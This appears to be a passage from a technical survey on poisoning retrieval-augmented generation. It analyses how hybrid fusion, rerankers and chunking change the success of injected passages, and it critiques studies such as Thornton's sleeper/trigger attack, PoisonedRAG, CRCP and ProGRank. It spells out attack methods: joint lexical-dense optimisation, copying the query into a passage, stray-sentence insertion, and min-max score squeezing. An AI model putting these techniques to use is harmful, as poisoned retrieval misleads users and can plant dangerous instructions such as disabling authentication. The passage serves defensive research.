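Operators mostly use hybrid retrieval to get better results on ordinary queries. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) combined BM25 with MiniLM and measured ranking quality on nine datasets. On Natural Questions, BM25 scored 0.382, MiniLM 0.505 and a weighted sum of the two 0.542. On HotpotQA, BM25 scored 0.682, MiniLM 0.520 and the weighted sum 0.699.

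Each retriever returns its top candidates, often 100 or 1,000, and a fusion rule ranks the combined set. One common rule adds ranks and another adds scores.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) gives each document the score

$$\text{RRF}(q,d)=\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{BM25}}(q,d)}+\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{dense}}(q,d)}$$

where r is the document's rank in a channel. In the simplest version, a channel that doesn't list the document adds nothing.

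| BM25 rank | Dense rank | RRF score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03279 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.02778 |
| 28 | 1 | 0.02776 |
| 61 | 61 | 0.01653 |
| absent | 1 | 0.01639 |

An injected passage that ranks first in the dense list and is absent from the BM25 list scores 1/61. A document at rank r in both lists scores 2/(60 + r), so any document in the top 61 of both lists outranks the injected passage. A document ranked second in the dense list outranks the passage if it appears anywhere in BM25's top 100, and a document ranked 100th in the dense list does so if BM25 ranks it 38th or better.

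The injected passage falls further when the two channels' rankings are more similar. If both rank the genuine documents in the same order, and the lists are long enough, the passage ends up 62nd. If two lists of 100 share only eight documents, those eight can rank above the passage and the top document in BM25's list can tie with it, so the passage still makes the top ten. The rankings probably differ most when a query and its best documents use different words, which is also when an operator most needs the dense channel.

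An attacker can get a passage into the top ten without ranking first in both lists. Suppose again that the channels agree on the order of the genuine documents and that the injected passage is first in the dense list. The tenth-best genuine document then scores 1/70 + 1/71 = 0.02837. The injected passage beats it with a BM25 rank as low as 23, which gives 1/61 + 1/83 = 0.02844. A passage that comes first in both lists gets the maximum score of 2/61.

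Some implementations fill in the missing ranks. Bruch and colleagues compute both scores for every candidate and rank the combined set by each score. Two lists of 100 that share 50 documents give a combined set of 150. The injected passage would come last in BM25's ranking of that set, which would add 1/210 to its fused score. A document with equal ranks in both channels would then have to be in the top 34 to outrank it, instead of the top 61. Leaving the missing ranks out is therefore better for an operator who wants one-channel passages to rank low.

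### The constant in the formula

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced the rule and chose 60 as its constant in a pilot study. They explain that the constant reduces the effect of an outlier system that ranks a document high, which is the kind of outlier an attack on one channel produces.

Their pilot study, however, merged 30 rankings, while a hybrid retriever merges two. With 30 rankings, a document that comes first in one and is absent from the rest scores 0.016, which is less than the 30/1,060 = 0.028 scored by a document that comes 1,000th in all 30. An attack on one of 30 systems would therefore achieve almost nothing, whereas the same attack on a hybrid retriever controls half of the total score.

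The constant η determines how many documents can beat a one-channel passage, which loses to any document in the top η + 1 of both lists. If the channels agree on the order of the genuine documents, the passage comes 62nd when η is 60 and seventh when η is 5.

Bruch and colleagues found that lowering the constant from 60 to 5 improved ranking quality on eight of the nine datasets and didn't change it on the ninth. The gains were small, such as from 0.514 to 0.521 on Natural Questions, but an operator who tunes only for quality would choose the lower constant and lose much of the protection.

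Raising the constant has the opposite effect. With a constant of at least 99 and 100 documents in each list, every document in both lists ranks above every document in only one. In Cormack and colleagues' pilot, mean average precision was 0.2142 with a constant of 100 and 0.2145 with 60, so raising the constant may reduce retrieval quality only slightly.

The protection also penalizes genuine passages that only one retriever finds. For a question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, a passage about "the villain Sauron" might rank first in the dense list and be absent from BM25's list. It would get the same score of 1/61 as an injected passage that ranked first in only one list, since RRF uses only ranks.

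### Weighted sums

The other rule adds the scores themselves. BM25 scores and dense scores have different ranges, so the system first rescales each to run from 0 to 1 for the query at hand:

$$\hat x(q,d)=\frac{x(q,d)-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}},\qquad s(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

Here v is the dense score, b is the BM25 score, and α is the weight of the dense channel. The hats mark rescaled scores. The minimum and maximum come from the query's candidates, including the injected passage. An extreme score in one channel therefore changes every other candidate's rescaled score in that channel, a problem RRF does not have.

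In the following example, α is 0.6 and the injected passage shares no words with the query. The last two columns give the fused scores when the injected passage's dense score is 1.6, slightly above the best genuine passage's, and when it is 5.0.

| Passage | BM25 | Dense | Fused, injected at 1.6 | Fused, injected at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine A | 14 | 1.5 | 0.780 | 0.355 |
| Genuine B | 20 | 1.3 | 0.700 | 0.445 |
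| Genuine C | 10 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Injected | 0 | 1.6 or 5.0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The injected passage scores 0.600 either way, but it moves from third place to first. The dense score of 5.0 increases the width of the dense score range from 0.6 to 4.0, so passage A's advantage over passage C shrinks from 0.83 to 0.125 of the range. The genuine passages' normalized dense scores are then all close to zero, so their combined scores depend mostly on BM25.

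In the limit, when the squeeze is complete, a one-channel passage beats a genuine passage d if

$$\alpha>(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

For any α above 0.5, the injected passage outranks every genuine passage, including the one with the best BM25 score. If α is 0.3, any genuine passage with a rescaled BM25 score above 0.43 outranks the injected one.

Scores as extreme as 5.0 require a retriever that uses the inner product. Li and colleagues found that Contriever's vectors for injected passages were about five times as long as those for genuine ones, so the example is realistic for that model. According to Bruch and colleagues, a good fusion rule should preserve the order of documents when their vectors are rescaled. Min-max scaling does this if every vector grows by the same factor, but the order changes when an attacker lengthens only one. Capping the length of passage vectors before fusion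 would prevent this.

Cosine scores can't exceed 1, but an injected passage can still compress the genuine passages' rescaled scores, though less severely. Suppose the genuine candidates have cosines from 0.55 to 0.75, the injected passage reaches 0.95, and α is 0.8. The highest genuine cosine then rescales to 0.5 instead of 1. Even with a perfect BM25 score, the passage with that cosine gets only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 and ranks below the injected passage, which gets 0.8.

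Bruch and colleagues recommend a variant that largely solves this, although they chose it for its stability across datasets. It replaces the lowest score in the candidate set with the lowest possible score, which is −1 for a cosine. The cosine of 0.75 is then rescaled to 1.75/1.95 = 0.90, and the genuine passage wins if its BM25 score is more than 41% of the highest BM25 score. The variant doesn't work for inner products, which have no lowest possible score.

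An attacker can also compress the rescaled BM25 scores of genuine passages, but less severely. In the Hamlet example, the injected passage scored 21.3 and the genuine one 6.91, so the genuine score rescales to 0.32 if the lowest score is zero. BM25 limits this effect by capping how much repeating a word can add to a score. With k1 at 1.2, a genuine passage of average length that contains every query word once scores at least 1/2.2, or 45%, of the highest possible score.

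On clean data, the weighted sum had better ranking quality than RRF with a constant of 60 on all nine datasets, for example 0.753 to 0.730 on SciFact. These results used an α of 0.8 and the rescaling that uses the lowest possible score. If an operator used the same weight with ordinary min-max scaling and an inner-product retriever, one extreme dense score could be enough to rank a passage first.

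### An attack optimized for the dense channel

Thornton tested a weighted sum against an attack that uses two documents. The first, called the sleeper, mostly discusses a legitimate topic such as access control, but includes phrases that bring its vector close to that of the second. The second, called the trigger, begins with similar harmless text and then gives dangerous instructions, such as switching off authentication in a configuration file.

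A gradient-guided search changed up to 15% of each document's tokens to raise its cosine similarity to chosen texts. The search had to keep the perplexity under GPT-2 below 100, so the documents remained mostly fluent and were much closer to ordinary text than the gibberish that Zhong and colleagues injected.

The collection held 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange. Thornton made 50 attacks and counted a retrieval as successful only if both documents reached the top five. With dense retrieval alone, 19 of the 50 attacks (38%) succeeded. With hybrid retrieval, none succeeded at any of the three dense weights tested (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7).

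A drop from 19 to 0 is unlikely to be chance, but zero out of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. That upper limit may be higher if the 50 attacks reused a few scenarios, because repeated attempts at the same scenario can give similar results and so provide less information than unrelated attacks. In a pilot with three attempts per scenario and a cutoff of ten results, the retriever returned both documents every time for data theft and never for bypassing authentication.

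The requirement that both documents appear also makes the hybrid result hard to compare with other studies. With vector retrieval alone, at least one of the two documents reached the top five in 72% of cases. Thornton doesn't report this figure for hybrid retrieval, so it could be zero or well above zero.

The missing figure matters because the trigger contains the harmful instructions. In a separate test with five language models, the sleeper alone never led to harmful output, but Thornton did not test the trigger alone. If the trigger alone can mislead a model, a hybrid retriever that returned only the trigger would have failed, even though the test would count that result as a success.

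Thornton attributes the result to the documents being similar in meaning to the query but containing few of its keywords, so BM25 ranked them lower. That may be right, but the trigger printed for the query about bypassing authentication in an enterprise contains "bypass", "enterprise" and "authentication". Competition from genuine documents is probably part of the explanation. With a dense weight of 0.7, a document with the highest cosine and no BM25 score gets 0.7. A genuine document with 0.8 on both scales gets 0.8, and a large collection of security questions may well contain five such documents.

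The same kind of attack succeeded under hybrid retrieval when the collection contained less on the subject. Thornton repeated it 25 times on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Both documents reached the top five in all 25 cases, with vectors alone and at all three hybrid weights. BM25 does not reliably stop these attacks, even though they were optimized only for the dense channel.

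Thornton nevertheless reports a 0% success rate for the attack on FEVER, because the documents also had to stay hidden, which meant appearing for fewer than 30% of harmless queries. On FEVER, they appeared for 92% to 100% of harmless queries on average. An attacker who wants to plant a false claim or an advertisement would have no reason to avoid appearing that often.

The attack on vectors alone may not have been very strong either, because the search worked in a proxy embedding space, while the index used an OpenAI embedding model whose parameters are not public. In a small case study on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor, Thornton optimized the attack documents with the system's own embedding model, MiniLM, and they ranked first or second in all three scenarios. The paper doesn't report how they ranked when BM25 scores were included.

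A hybrid retriever lets the operator look for attacks that target only one channel. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a tool that searches for hubs, which are items retrieved for unusually many queries. An item optimized for similarity of meaning may be a hub only in the dense channel, and a keyword-stuffed item may be one only in the lexical channel. The tool can check each channel separately, before fusion hides the difference.

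### Attacks on both channels at once

Thornton then gave the search a joint objective that added overlap with the query's keywords to cosine similarity. The search also favoured words from the query when choosing replacements. In all 25 trials, both documents reached the top five at all three weights. Average keyword overlap was 1.00, the maximum, and average cosine similarity was between 0.81 and 0.84.

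The paper still presents hybrid retrieval as a substantial obstacle to such an attacker, because success fell from 38% with vectors alone to between 20% and 44%. However, the 38% counts attacks in which the retriever returned both documents, while the hybrid figures also require that the documents stayed hidden on harmless queries. The table shows the two measures side by side.

| Retrieval and attack | Documents in collection | Both retrieved | Both retrieved and hidden |
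|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors alone, optimized for vectors | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Hybrid, optimized for vectors | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid, optimized for vectors (FEVER) | 2,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Hybrid, optimized for both channels | 2,000 | 100% | 20–44% |

The joint attack on hybrid retrieval succeeded more often than the original attack on vectors. The success rate rose from 6% to between 20% and 44% when success required the documents to stay hidden, and from 38% to 100% when it did not.

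These results don't show that hybrid retrieval is more vulnerable than vectors alone. The joint attack is stronger, and Thornton doesn't report how it does against vectors alone. It was also tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents, about 1/34 of the full collection. If the sample is random, its fifth-best genuine document would rank around 170th in the full collection. An injected document in the joint test therefore had to outrank much weaker matches to reach the top five.

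The 0% for hybrid retrieval and the 100% for the joint attack come from different attacks on different collections. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the collection, someone would have to run both attacks on the full collection, with dense retrieval alone and with hybrid retrieval, and report each document's rank.

In a simpler attack, Thornton added keywords to the documents at five densities, up to 15% of all tokens, and tried each density with five fusion weights. None of the 25 configurations got both documents into the top five. This is puzzling, because 15% of a 300-word document is 45 words, and if these were three query words repeated 15 times each, BM25 would give each of them 2.04 times its rarity weight at average document length, close to the ceiling of 2.2.

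BM25 therefore probably didn't stop the documents, unless most of the added keywords came from outside the query. The strategies included query keywords, attack-related terms and random words from the collection. Thornton says that keyword injection makes the documents easier to detect, and that a monitoring score comparing sensitive and harmless queries reveals them. That explains how an operator might catch the documents, but not why the retriever didn't return them.

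Thornton recommends a dense weight of 0.5 or less, but in the joint test the attacker did best at the lowest weight. The documents were retrieved and stayed hidden in 11 of 25 trials at a weight of 0.3, in 9 at 0.5 and in 5 at 0.7. The retriever returned both documents in every trial, so the whole difference comes from how often they appeared for harmless queries. The test, with five scenarios repeated five times each, is too small to establish a trend, but it does not support preferring the lower weights against this attacker.

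Thornton did not measure how the weights affect ordinary results. Bruch and colleagues found that a weight of 0.8 worked well on the three datasets their dense model had been trained on, so lowering it to 0.5 or below could reduce ranking quality on similar data. The reduction may be much smaller on data that is unlike the dense model's training data and on which BM25 does well.

### Copied questions in a hybrid retriever

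An attacker can also aim at both channels without any optimization, because copying the question works against BM25 and dense models alike.

Sung and colleagues combined BM25 with LSA, the older vector method, using reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60 on the top 100 candidates from each channel. They tested this hybrid against the same attack they had used on the separate channels, injecting five passages per query, each a copy of the question with an instruction attached.

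| Retriever | SciFact retrieval success | NFCorpus retrieval success |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| LSA | 100% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 91.0% |

On NFCorpus, the hybrid returned injected passages for more queries than either channel did alone. It exceeded BM25 by only about 11 of the 323 queries, so the difference may not hold on another collection, but RRF can produce such an increase. For example, a passage ranked 12th in both channels misses both top tens, but after fusion it outranks a genuine document ranked first in one channel and 28th or lower in the other. RRF favors documents that both channels rank fairly high, which hinders passages made for one channel but helps those that copy the question.

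The pattern also appeared when Sung and colleagues put the passages for all queries into NFCorpus at once. The hybrid then returned a passage written for the query in 100% of cases, compared with 97.2% for BM25 and 80.5% for LSA.

Combining BM25 and dense scores did not reduce the damage to the ranking either. Ranking quality fell 61% on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.183, and 40% on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.160, almost the same percentage losses as for BM25 alone. On SciFact, all five injected passages were in the top ten for nearly every query.

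A single injected passage reached the top ten for every SciFact query and for 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. The attacker's other four passages mainly pushed genuine documents down, and ranking quality on SciFact fell from 0.328 with one passage to 0.232 with three and 0.183 with five.

Attaching the instruction to copies of the question weakened the attack on NFCorpus, as it had for BGE-small. The hybrid's ranking quality was 0.038 higher than with bare copies. The increase was 0.045 for LSA and 0.004 for BM25, so most of LSA's sensitivity to extra text carried over to the hybrid. On SciFact, the instruction made almost no difference to any of the three.

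This hybrid was weak. Adding LSA to BM25 lowered ranking quality on clean SciFact data from 0.662 to 0.465. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how much a good dense channel adds on clean data.

A better dense model would probably not keep the copies out. BGE-small on its own returned them for nearly every query. If BM25 and BGE-small both rank a copied question near the top, RRF gives it close to the maximum score. A weighted sum would do the same, because a passage with nearly the highest score from both retrievers gets nearly 1 whatever α is. Sung and colleagues did not test BM25 combined with BGE-small.

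### SafeRAG's comparison of four retrievers

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, compared a dense retriever, BM25, a hybrid of the two, and that hybrid followed by a reranker. They call the dense retriever DPR, but its embedding model is a Chinese version of BGE. The dataset has 100 questions about Chinese news from August and September 2024, with attack texts that people wrote or checked.

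In an attack that Liang and colleagues call silver noise, each injected text is true and restates one fact from the answer in slightly different words. Together, these texts crowd out passages with the other facts. The hybrid with a reranker withstood this attack best, followed by the plain hybrid, BM25 and the dense retriever. The researchers suggest that the two hybrids tend to return varied genuine passages instead of many similar attack texts.

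Which retriever was most susceptible depended on the attack. When the injected text was a genuine passage with a few small edits that made it contradict the original, the hybrid with a reranker was the most susceptible. When it was a fake safety warning telling the model to refuse, the dense retriever did worst, although the warning quotes the user's question in full and so might be expected to affect BM25 most. Hidden advertisements affected all four retrievers about equally.

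The noise result has little bearing on whether a hybrid retriever keeps out false passages. An edited news passage has nearly the same words and meaning as the original, so BM25 and the dense retriever should each score the two passages nearly the same, and no way of combining those scores would separate them.

The tests were also very small. For each contradiction, the dataset contains two genuine passages and one altered one, and the retriever returns two. If the search covers only those three, picking two at random would include the altered passage two times out of three.

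Liang and colleagues' measure of retrieval accuracy can hide differences as well. It averages the share of genuine passages that the retriever finds and the share of attack passages that it leaves out:

$$\text{RA}=\frac{\text{recall of genuine passages}+(1-\text{recall of attack passages})}{2}$$

A retriever that returns every passage has an accuracy of 0.5, as does one that returns none, so two retrievers with the same accuracy can expose the language model to very different numbers of injected passages. No one appears to have replicated the ranking of the four retrievers on a larger collection or in another language.

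## Adding a reranker

Under reciprocal rank fusion, a passage that ranks first in the dense list but is absent from BM25's can drop to 62nd place. That keeps it out of the top ten, but if an operator reranks the top 100 candidates, the passage can return to the top ten because the reranker scores every candidate from scratch.

A cross-encoder reads the query and the passage together, so it can demote a passage that ranked high on vector similarity. A string of basketball words can have a vector close to those of thousands of basketball questions, but the cross-encoder compares the string with one particular question, and it is trained to score passages highly when they answer that question. The string doesn't answer it, so it should score low.

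The training labels concern relevance, not truth, so a cross-encoder has no more reason than a retriever to reject "Marlowe wrote Hamlet".

### Two rankings to get through

If the retriever passes on B candidates and the reranker keeps m of them, an injected passage a has to satisfy two conditions:

$$a\in\text{Top}_B(q;s)\quad\text{and}\quad a\in\text{Top}_m(q;r)$$

where s is the retriever's score and r the reranker's. The reranker can't bring in a passage that the retriever missed, so an attacker who thinks only about the reranker may fail at the first condition. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) took documents altered by two earlier attacks on rerankers and ran them through a dense retriever. On MS MARCO's document collection, 38.6% of them were no longer among the 100 candidates.

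However, B is larger than m, so the first condition is easier to meet than in a system without a reranker. Suppose a system used to return the top five passages and now reranks the top 100. An injected passage at rank 80 was harmless before, but now it reaches the language model if the reranker ranks it high enough. Adding a reranker can therefore raise or lower the retrieval success rate.

### Attacks that fail after chunking and reranking

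*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured answer success with a retriever alone and with a pipeline that also splits documents into chunks and reranks them. The attacks included PoisonedRAG, which puts the question in front of a false text; *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues), which optimizes each passage jointly against the retriever and the language model; and the paper's own attack, CRCP, which also targets the reranker. The table gives answer success rates with GPT-4o before and after chunking and reranking were added.

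| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% → 13.25% | 87.56% → 16.71% | 85.30% → 15.31% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% → 32.16% | 93.75% → 34.75% | 90.10% → 35.75% |
| CRCP | 92.81% → 92.19% | 92.63% → 91.76% | 90.07% → 89.15% |

Results were similar with five other language models. The full pipeline also reduced the loss of correct answers. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG lowered the share of correct answers from 46.2% to 32.6% with the retriever alone, but only from 45.1% to 40.3% with the full pipeline.

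With the retriever alone, 88.2% of answers matched the attacker's and 32.6% contained the correct one. These add up to 120.8%, so at least 20.8% of answers contained both, and the 88.2% figure overstates how often the model was misled.

CRCP starts with a passage that GPT-4o writes in an encyclopedic style, with the false answer stated outright. A gradient-guided search then replaces tokens to raise the sum

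$$1.0\,L_{\text{ret}}+2.0\,L_{\text{rr}}+0.5\,L_{\text{coh}}-0.3\,L_{\text{boundary}}$$

L_ret is the similarity between the query and the passage's chunks, and L_rr is the reranker's score. L_coh measures how close each token in a chunk is to the query, and L_boundary measures how much the similarity changes when the chunk boundaries shift at random. The attacker needs only an open model with an architecture similar to that of the victim's reranker. Nie and colleagues say that attacks transfer well between such models, but they cite the table below, which doesn't test transfer.

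| Version of CRCP | Answer success, GPT-4o on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| All four terms | 92.19% |
| Without the boundary term | 61.3% |
| Without the reranker term | 55.8% |
| Without the coherence term | 43.4% |
| Retrieval term only | 14.2% |

Optimizing for retrieval alone leaves the attack about as weak as PoisonedRAG. Nie and colleagues call the reranker term the most important one, but in this table removing the coherence term lowers success more (49 points compared with 36). In the text, they give the drop from removing coherence as 19 points instead. In another experiment, lowering the weight of the reranker term from 2.0 to 0.5 reduced success to 45.3%, which is lower than with no reranker term. The large gap between the full attack and the retrieval-only version is probably real, but the sizes of the individual effects are unreliable.

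### How much of the drop comes from the reranker

The results for the full pipeline combine two changes, and chunking could account for much of the effect. The chunks were 128, 256 or 512 characters long. A chunk of 128 characters holds about 20 words, a fifth of the 100-word passages that Karpukhin and colleagues used. PoisonedRAG's passage about Tim Cook has 47 words, so it would fit into one chunk of 512 characters but break into about three chunks of 128.

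Nie and colleagues measured the damage from chunking before the reranker comes in. They divided the similarity of a document's best chunk by the similarity of the whole document:

$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\,s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

With 128-character chunks, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, 0.30 for Joint-GCG and 0.81 for CRCP. With 512-character chunks, PoisonedRAG's median was about 0.71. At that median, if a whole document has a cosine of 0.9 with the query, its best chunk has a cosine of only 0.64, which may be too low for the chunk to be retrieved and reach the reranker.

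These values are odd for PoisonedRAG. The attack puts the question first, so the first chunk contains the whole question with less false text to dilute it. That chunk should match the query at least as well as the full document, so the ratio should be close to or above 1.

For Joint-GCG the loss is easier to understand. Wang and colleagues optimize a sequence of 32 tokens and attach it to the question and the false text. At four characters per token, the sequence would fill a 128-character chunk by itself and leave the question and the false answer to the following chunks. The search minimizes

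$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\mathbf{1}[a\in T_k(q)]\cdot L_{\text{gen}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{ret}}$$

where L_gen is low when the language model is likely to give the attacker's answer and L_ret is low when the passage is similar to the query. The weight α shrinks as the passage pulls ahead of the genuine ones. If its lead over the best genuine passage is twice the average gap between neighbouring results, α is 0.12, so nearly all the effort goes into the language model. No term covers a reranker or a chunk boundary.

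In the original tests of Joint-GCG, with one injected document per query and Contriever as the retriever, Llama 3 gave the attacker's answer to 92% of Natural Questions queries and Qwen2 to 95%. Unoptimized documents of the same kind succeeded for 50% and 34%, respectively. However, the attack needs the language model's parameters, and its documents were less effective against other language models. On MS MARCO, documents made for Llama 3 succeeded for 41% of queries on Qwen2, and optimization added only two percentage points on GPT-4o. Nie and colleagues' starting value of 90.10% for GPT-4o on MS MARCO is therefore surprisingly high, unless they injected more documents per query.

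Nie and colleagues' results for CRCP, an attack designed to survive chunking, give one estimate of how chunk size affects attack success when a reranker is always present. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, across three retrievers and two rerankers, success ranged from 89% to 94% with 512-character chunks and from 80% to 85% with 128-character chunks. It fell to between 70% and 74% when the system embedded the whole document before splitting it. These changes reduced success by roughly 10 to 20 points. The choice of reranker made little difference.

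### Rerankers tested without chunking

Qian also tested rerankers against the reworded genuine passages, which are about 100 tokens long and didn't need splitting. Adding a small cross-encoder, MiniLM-L6, lowered the retrieval success rate in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. Stronger rerankers lowered it to between 68.4% and 68.9%, and combining reranking with hybrid retrieval lowered it to 67.3%. When Qian adapted the attack to the MiniLM reranker, the rate rose to 79.4%.

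A drop of 11 to 16 points is far smaller than the 75 points that PoisonedRAG lost in Nie and colleagues' pipeline. The two experiments used different attacks, and Qian measured retrieval while Nie and colleagues measured answers. Still, Qian's passages start as relevant text, so a cross-encoder is unlikely to reject them. Lee and Kim's test is consistent with this, since a cross-encoder left at least one of their fluent false passages in the top ten for most questions.

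PoisonedRAG's passages are also fluent and state an answer to the question, so a reranker alone probably didn't remove most of them. Chunking more likely caused most of the drop to 13%. Adding a reranker is therefore unlikely to produce as large a drop for an operator who indexes passages of 100 words or more.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* separates the pipeline stages when testing hidden instructions. It first freezes the list of retrieved documents, alters the one at rank 10 and adds only the reranker, so any change in this step must come from the reranker. In a later step, the altered document competes in retrieval again.

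### Query words in irrelevant text

Rerankers rank some injected passages highly even though they don't answer the query. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin also tested rerankers on random passages with the query added at the front. They used five such passages for each of 97 queries and checked where the rerankers placed them among BM25's top 100 results. In another test, they took a passage that the reranker had ranked first for the query and added a random, unrelated sentence at the end. The table shows how often the altered passages reached the top five.

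| Model | Query once | Query twice | Query three times | Relevant passage with a stray sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L12 reranker | 36.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% | 92.6% |
| MonoT5-base reranker | 26.6% | 51.8% | 61.2% | 96.9% |
| MonoT5-large reranker | 25.6% | 48.9% | 57.1% | 88.0% |
| RankT5-base reranker | 8.5% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 97.3% |
| BGE-base retriever | 1.6% | 28.5% | 42.9% | 59.6% |

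With one copy of the query in the injected passage, all four rerankers did worse than the dense retriever, BGE-base. The comparison isn't quite fair, because injected passages competed with 100 others in the reranker tests and with the whole collection of 8.8 million in the BGE-base test. But a random passage that contains the full query would often reach BM25's top 100, so the conditions for the rerankers are realistic.

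These results weaken the idea that a cross-encoder scores passages by whether they answer the question, since an off-topic passage with the question pasted in front contains no answer. Position also matters, as moving the query from the start of the passage to the end cut MonoT5-base's rate from 26.6% to 3.7%. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and MonoT5-large was about as vulnerable as MonoT5-base.

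The last column of the table is more worrying for a RAG system, because the attacker's sentence can say anything. The attacker also doesn't need to copy a relevant passage. When GPT-4o wrote passages of about 100 words for each query and Tamber and Lin put the stray sentence at the start, the altered passages ranked first in 25% to 54% of cases, depending on the reranker. Hateful sentences did about as well as harmless ones.

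Language models that grade relevance, here GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, behaved differently. They rated passages from 0 to 3 and hardly ever gave a 2 or 3 to an irrelevant passage with the query copied into it. GPT-4o did so in at most 0.2% of cases. Llama's main weakness was scrambled text with the query's keywords at the end, which it rated highly in 22.3% of cases. When a relevant passage opened with a stray sentence, GPT-4o still gave it at least a 2 in 97.9% of cases. That rating is defensible because the passage still answers the question, but it means grading by relevance won't keep the added sentence out.

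Tamber and Lin also trained a classifier to recognize both kinds of passage. It missed at most 2.2% of the passages with a copied query and wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.2% of clean passages, depending on the collection. A second version, which differed only in the sentences used for training, missed up to 11.6% of copied queries and flagged 12.6% of the clean passages in FiQA. Such a filter could complement a reranker, but an operator would have to test it on their own collection.

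### One added word

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, changed a single word in documents that a reranker had already ranked. They averaged the query's word vectors, found the vocabulary word closest to that average and put it into the document. A BERT-based reranker and MonoT5 each ordered BM25's top 100 results for the same 97 queries. An attack counted as successful if the document rose at least one place.

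| Placement of the word | BERT, success | BERT, average gain | MonoT5, success | MonoT5, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best position found with gradients | 87–91% | 9–13 places | 59–65% | 8–12 places |
| At the start | 44–57% | 4–8 places | 50–57% | 6–9 places |
| In place of the most similar word | 31–38% | 2–5 places | 46–54% | 4–7 places |

The ranges cover two sets of queries. The 91% figure is for one of these sets, with the BERT reranker and an attacker who has its parameters. It is high partly because the attacker tries the word at each of 20 promising positions and keeps the version with the highest score. If each insertion independently had a one-in-ten chance of raising the document's rank, at least one of the 20 would succeed 88% of the time.

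The simpler placements need a comparison with a random word, which Karmakar and colleagues don't report. Almost any edit changes a reranker's score a little, and some of these changes will move the document up, so a success rate of 31% may be no better than a random word's.

A document can also rise in rank without reaching the top results. Documents between ranks 40 and 80 were the easiest to move, but a gain of 13 places takes a document from rank 60 to rank 47, which still leaves it out if the system passes ten documents to the language model. The experiment shows how sensitive the scores are to small edits. This matters most to someone who can make only small edits, such as a contributor to an existing page, but the author of an injected passage controls all of its text and can copy the whole question into it.

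### A reranking step that looks for instability

Ordinary rerankers estimate relevance, and the diversity reranker that Sung and colleagues tried penalizes near-copies. In *ProGRank*, Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) propose a reranker that looks for signs that a passage has been optimized. They assume that an optimized passage's high similarity to the query often depends on a few fragile features, so the match becomes unstable when some of them are missing.

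ProGRank disturbs each candidate about 20 times by hiding a tenth of its tokens at random and switching off random parts of the encoder. Each time, it computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small set of the retriever's parameters. If g_1 to g_R are these gradients, their consistency is

$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\left\lVert\frac1R\sum_r g_r\right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac1R\sum_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

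Identical gradients give a consistency of 1. If half of them are (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the consistency is 0.71. ProGRank turns this into a penalty, −log Rep, and adds a second penalty for how far the least stable runs stray from the average gradient. The new score is

$$\tilde s=s-w\,(P_{\text{dr}}+P_{\text{rep}}),\qquad w=\sigma(s-\mu)$$

where P_rep is the penalty for low consistency, P_dr is the penalty for straying, μ is a score near the top of the candidate list and σ is the logistic function. The factor w is supposed to apply the penalties mainly to high-scoring passages. Because s is a cosine, though, s − μ is rarely more than a few tenths in either direction, and w stays between about 0.4 and 0.6 for nearly every passage.

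The penalties are also large compared with cosine similarities. With the published settings, a passage whose least stable runs deviate from the average by 20% gets a P_dr of 1.4, and one whose runs deviate by 50% gets 4.3. Half the difference is 1.45, which is more than the gap between almost any two cosines. As printed, the formula therefore ranks passages mostly by stability and only secondarily by similarity to the query.

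Yin and colleagues tested it with 100 queries from each of three datasets and 50 clean passages per query. The attacks were the gradient-optimized version of PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG, and a related attack, LIAR-RAG. The table shows answer success averaged over the three attacks when the language model receives five passages. GRADA is another reranker designed against injected passages, and GMTP is the token-masking defence that Kim and colleagues tested on ColBERTv2.

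| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 67.8% | 79.9% | not given |
| GRADA | 5.5% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 0.90 |
| GMTP | 6.4% | 1.3% | 11.6% | 14.60 |
| ProGRank | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 4.73 |

ProGRank has the lowest attack success rates, but they may be based on very few answers. On MS MARCO under PoisonedRAG, GRADA and ProGRank both answered correctly in 40.0% of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.492 for GRADA and 0.516 for ProGRank. These values match 40 correct answers out of 100 for GRADA and 4 out of 10 for ProGRank. Several other ProGRank results also fit a sample of ten. If none of ten attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

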